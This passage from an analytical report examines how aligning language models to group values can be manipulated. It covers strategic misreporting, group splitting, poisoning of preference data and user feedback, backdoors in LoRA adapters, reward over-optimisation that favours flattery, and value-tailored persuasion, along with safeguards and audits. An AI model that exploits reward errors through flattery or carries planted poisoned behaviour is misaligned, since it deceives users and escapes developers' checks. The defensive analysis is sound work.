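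With the median, the third group's claim of 1.0 doesn't change the setting, because the middle report is still 0.4. Claiming less than 0.4 would only move the setting further from what the group wants. The drawback is that the median also stays at 0.4 if the group sincerely wants 1.0.

Preference training can reward exaggeration, just as averaging does. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences give people a reason to misreport. With one of them, a single strategic person can make the trained policy almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In the paper's example, this person gains influence by overstating a preference about a feature nobody really cares about. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also describes annotators as strategic once they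 understand how a system combines their answers.

Completely removing the incentive to misreport can greatly reduce the average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that if a method makes honesty the best choice for all $k$ participants, then in the worst case it achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average reward. With five participants, that is 20%. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result that any voting rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. The median in the example avoids this restriction because the settings lie on a line and each group prefers a result closer to the setting it wants.

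Their remedy extends the median to many features. It estimates each person's reward from their comparisons, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under a cautious estimate of those medians. People can still gain by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as each person makes more comparisons. The guarantee assumes that a model can adjust each feature independently, which may not hold for moral values. In the steering experiments on the cultural map, vectors for two different axes moved the models along nearly the same path.

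Guided decoding and fine-tuning can both use the same combined reward, so choosing between them doesn't remove groups' incentive to exaggerate their views. Giving each group its own adapter or reward model ends the competition between groups, but factions within a group then have the same incentive.

### When the same view counts twice

Suppose a system gives "go" and "stay" equal weight, and someone then splits "stay" into "stay because she needs you" and "stay because it is your duty". If the system weights all three options equally, the share for staying rises from 50% to 67%, although nobody has changed their mind.

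A group can also manipulate the median by splitting. If the group that wants 0.6 registers as three groups, the reports are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The median rises from 0.4 to 0.6, while the average rises only to 0.48. A rule that resists exaggeration can therefore be more vulnerable to a change in how people define the groups.

A developer can prevent this by making the parts share the original weight, so that each version of "stay" gets 25%. Weighting groups by population does this automatically when every person belongs to exactly one group. Wu and Bodhwani point out that the usual weighted sum doesn't work for overlapping groups. If the groups are young people and Buddhists, for example, it counts young Buddhists twice.

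Near-duplicate answers cause a related problem in reward models. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show that adding near-copies of existing answers can significantly change the reward that standard training learns. Their alternative gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others. But whoever chooses the measure of similarity decides, for example, whether need and duty count as separate reasons.

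### False data and flawed rewards

Data poisoning means adding false or malicious examples to the data a model learns from. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained adapters with DPO on preference data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. Training raised the share of poisoned pairs in which the model preferred the attacker's answer from 6.5% to 98.7% for Pythia and from 1.3% to 99.6% for Qwen. The effect carried over only partly to new prompts. Both models still improved on the ordinary benchmark, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the poisoning.

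A larger dataset may not protect against poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) claims that an attack needs about the same number of poisoned samples however large the dataset is. In the paper's experiments, later training on at least 100 corrective examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and similar training brought it close to zero in a Pythia model. But those examples targeted the planted behaviour directly, which a developer can't do without knowing what the attacker planted.

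An attacker may not need access to the training data. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that people with ordinary access to a service's feedback buttons could change a model's behaviour for all users. A few hundred examples had a measurable effect, even when the training data also included honest feedback. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes filtering and weighting feedback from anonymous users, for whom contracts and test questions are impractical. A group adapter that learns from live ratings is especially vulnerable, because a small community may supply few honest ratings to offset an attacker's. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) argues that feedback can also shift models without an attack.

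Even honest raters may not catch false records of their own choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models. It took corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels to halve the reward signal, yet accuracy on the usual test hardly changed. With half the labels corrupted, best-of-n selection did no better than picking a draft at random, even though the reward model's scores kept rising with more drafts.

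Rising scores without real improvement are a sign of reward over-optimisation, in which a system exploits a reward model's errors. Suppose one draft in a hundred contains flattery that the group dislikes but the reward model scores above everything else. Best-of-n returns a flattering draft whenever the set contains one, which has a 15% chance of happening with 16 drafts and a 47% chance with 64.

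Fine-tuning on the same reward model has the same weakness. If the flattering answer gets a reward of 2 and all others get 1, the reward-weighted policy gives it a probability of 7% when $\beta$ is 0.5 and 60% when $\beta$ is 0.2. The developer can limit the damage with fewer drafts or a higher $\beta$, but the answers then move less towards the group's real preferences. Fresh judgements from members are the best check, because they don't share the reward model's errors. If the check fails, the developer can switch off a reward model used in decoding, but has to retrain a fine-tuned model or restore an earlier version.

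### Values as a means of persuasion

A description of a group's values can help a model represent the group, but it can also help someone persuade its members. If an operator knows that a user puts duty to parents first, a model could present an expensive care plan as the choice of a good daughter. Inference-time methods make this easy because the operator can put a different value profile in every prompt. An adapter trained on members' writing might make the appeal sound more natural, but it would fit the group as a whole better than it would fit any one member.

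*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how much a model tends to use manipulative tactics and how well it succeeds. It measures success by comparing changes in belief and behaviour between people who interact with a model and people who read a static card. People who start out neutral or in agreement can become more convinced, and those who start out opposed can switch sides.

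This comparison measures a model's whole persuasive effect, including the quality of its arguments and its ability to answer objections, so a large change of belief in an ordinary conversation doesn't show that moral tailoring caused it. To isolate the effect of tailoring, researchers would have to give some participants arguments based on their own values and others equally strong arguments based on different values.

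OpenAI says it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. This commitment doesn't cover products that other businesses build on OpenAI's models, where those businesses write the instructions. OpenAI also says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit the user.

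### Safeguards

Fixed limits are the main protection against a harmful setting that a group's majority or leaders support. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for model behaviour, treats human safety and human rights as paramount. It includes a few limits that neither developers nor users can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. Most of the limits are prohibitions, for example on contributing to direct physical harm. Under these rules, a setting for family duty could change the model's advice to the daughter, but couldn't allow the model to help lock her in the house.

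OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August 18, 2026 update to these rules that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This could matter when a user claims that everyone in a community holds the same view. The rules are a target that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't fully meet yet. They don't bind someone who fine-tunes another developer's open model.

European Union law offers some protection against covert persuasion. The AI Act prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Data protection law generally requires explicit consent or another specific legal ground for using personal data that reveals political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs. Neither law specifies whose moral preferences a model should follow.

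Disclosure lets users challenge a setting, but a notice that reads only "adapted to your culture" gives them nothing specific to dispute. A useful notice would name the group, the source and date of its data, the number of people who answered, and the share who disagreed. It would also let the user turn the setting off.

Logs help investigators find out who changed a setting. They should record the prompt or adapter, the weight given to each group, the data version and the person who approved each change. Logging whole conversations, however, could expose users' religious or political views.

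Provenance records show where data and adapters came from. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends signed files and hashes, which are short codes that change if a file does. These show whether someone has replaced an adapter, but not whether its maker trained it on poisoned data. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) looks for hidden behaviour using only the adapter's weights. It generally assumes that the attacker hasn't tailored the attack to evade detection, so a clean result offers limited reassurance.

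Good records also make it easier to respect consent. If a community withdraws its data, a developer can delete its examples from a prompt immediately, but has to retrain an adapter to remove their influence.

Outside auditors can test for manipulation that a company has missed or does not want to find. They should choose their own questions, compare the model's answers with those of group members, and check for groups that someone has split or counted twice. They can also remove one supplier's data at a time to see whether any supplier has an unusually large effect. With survey summaries or examples in a prompt, auditors only need to rerun the test questions after each removal. With fine-tuning, checking all of 20 suppliers would take 20 more training runs for each group.
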